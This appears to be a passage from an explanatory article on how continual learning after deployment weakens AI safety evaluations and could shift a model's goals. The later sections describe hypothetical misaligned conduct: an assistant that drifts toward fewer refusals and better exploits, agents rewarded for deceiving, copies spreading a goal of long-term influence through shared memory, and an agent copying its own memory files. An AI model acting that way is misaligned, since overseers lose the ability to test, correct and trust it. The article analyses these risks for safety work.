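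These measurements don't support a strong form of either missing assumption. Notes and weight updates after release can both add something, but neither is reliable, and a developer has to choose the method that suits the kind of change.

### Tests of a model that keeps changing

Much of AI safety practice relies on models not learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as training, freezing, evaluating and deploying. A government institute that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons is therefore testing the same weights that the public will use. If those weights keep changing, the test results apply less and less to the model in use. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, makes the same point about alignment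 methods, including training on feedback, many of which assume a single unchanging base model.

The Oxford article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from its users' reactions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, most of them for honest reasons, so it learns to refuse less. After six months, without any attack, its abilities and refusals no longer match what the original tests found. These are thought experiments, but the GPT-4o episode makes the drop in refusals easy to believe.

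One proposal is to set a limit on how far a model may drift before someone has to test it again. The limit would have to be very strict. Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests and the current one to a fraction $p$. The KL divergence of the current model from the tested one must then be at least

$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

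If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and the limit on the divergence is 0.02, $p$ can rise to about 1.2%, so a limit that seems tight would allow twelve times as many harmful answers. Measuring the change in the weights instead wouldn't be safer, because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in behaviour.

Keeping the weights frozen doesn't completely solve the problem either. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent may build up months of memories after release, each shaped by what it did before. Testers could invent just as many memories, but they couldn't easily reproduce that kind of history. Memories are at least easier to correct than weights, because someone can delete a harmful memory, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a single lesson from the weights.

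Developers also try to keep models from learning dangerous information by leaving it out of the pretraining data. A model that keeps learning after deployment could pick it up later. An attacker could supply the material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

Patel concludes that governments shouldn't base rules on a single check before release, and that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense. He also expects continual learning to make companies release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it to the public. If a model learned mainly from its users, such a delay would give competitors' models four more months of experience.

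### How a model's goals could change

Learning after release could affect a model's aims as well as its abilities. During post-training, developers choose the tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares later learning to on-the-job training that nobody designed with values in mind. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become more manipulative. Wang and colleagues' simulated student, who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, is arguably an early example of a user rewarding an agent for the wrong thing. Narrow training can also have broad effects, as when training a model to write insecure code made it express hostility to people in general.

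A model might also change its goals by thinking about them. If it finds that being helpful conflicts with being harmless, it may put one above the other or adopt a simpler principle that covers both. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematization, and his main example is a person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up a utilitarian. A model without memory loses such a conclusion when the chat ends, but one that keeps its conclusions could act on them for months. The article describes this kind of reflection as likely, but says that several other researchers disagree.

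Copies of a model may also share what they learn. Alex Mallen, whose argument the article cites, thinks this could favour the goal of gaining long-term influence. Unlike most goals, it gives a model a special reason to influence what later copies value, so it could spread through a shared memory even if it began in only a few copies.

This is still mostly conjecture, and some of it may be preventable. Developers could repeat a little training on the model's intended character before each update, which would fit easily into a schedule like Cursor's. They could also store what the model learns in text files instead of its weights. A misbehaving agent could copy text files more easily than weights, but people and monitoring software can read them and see what has changed.
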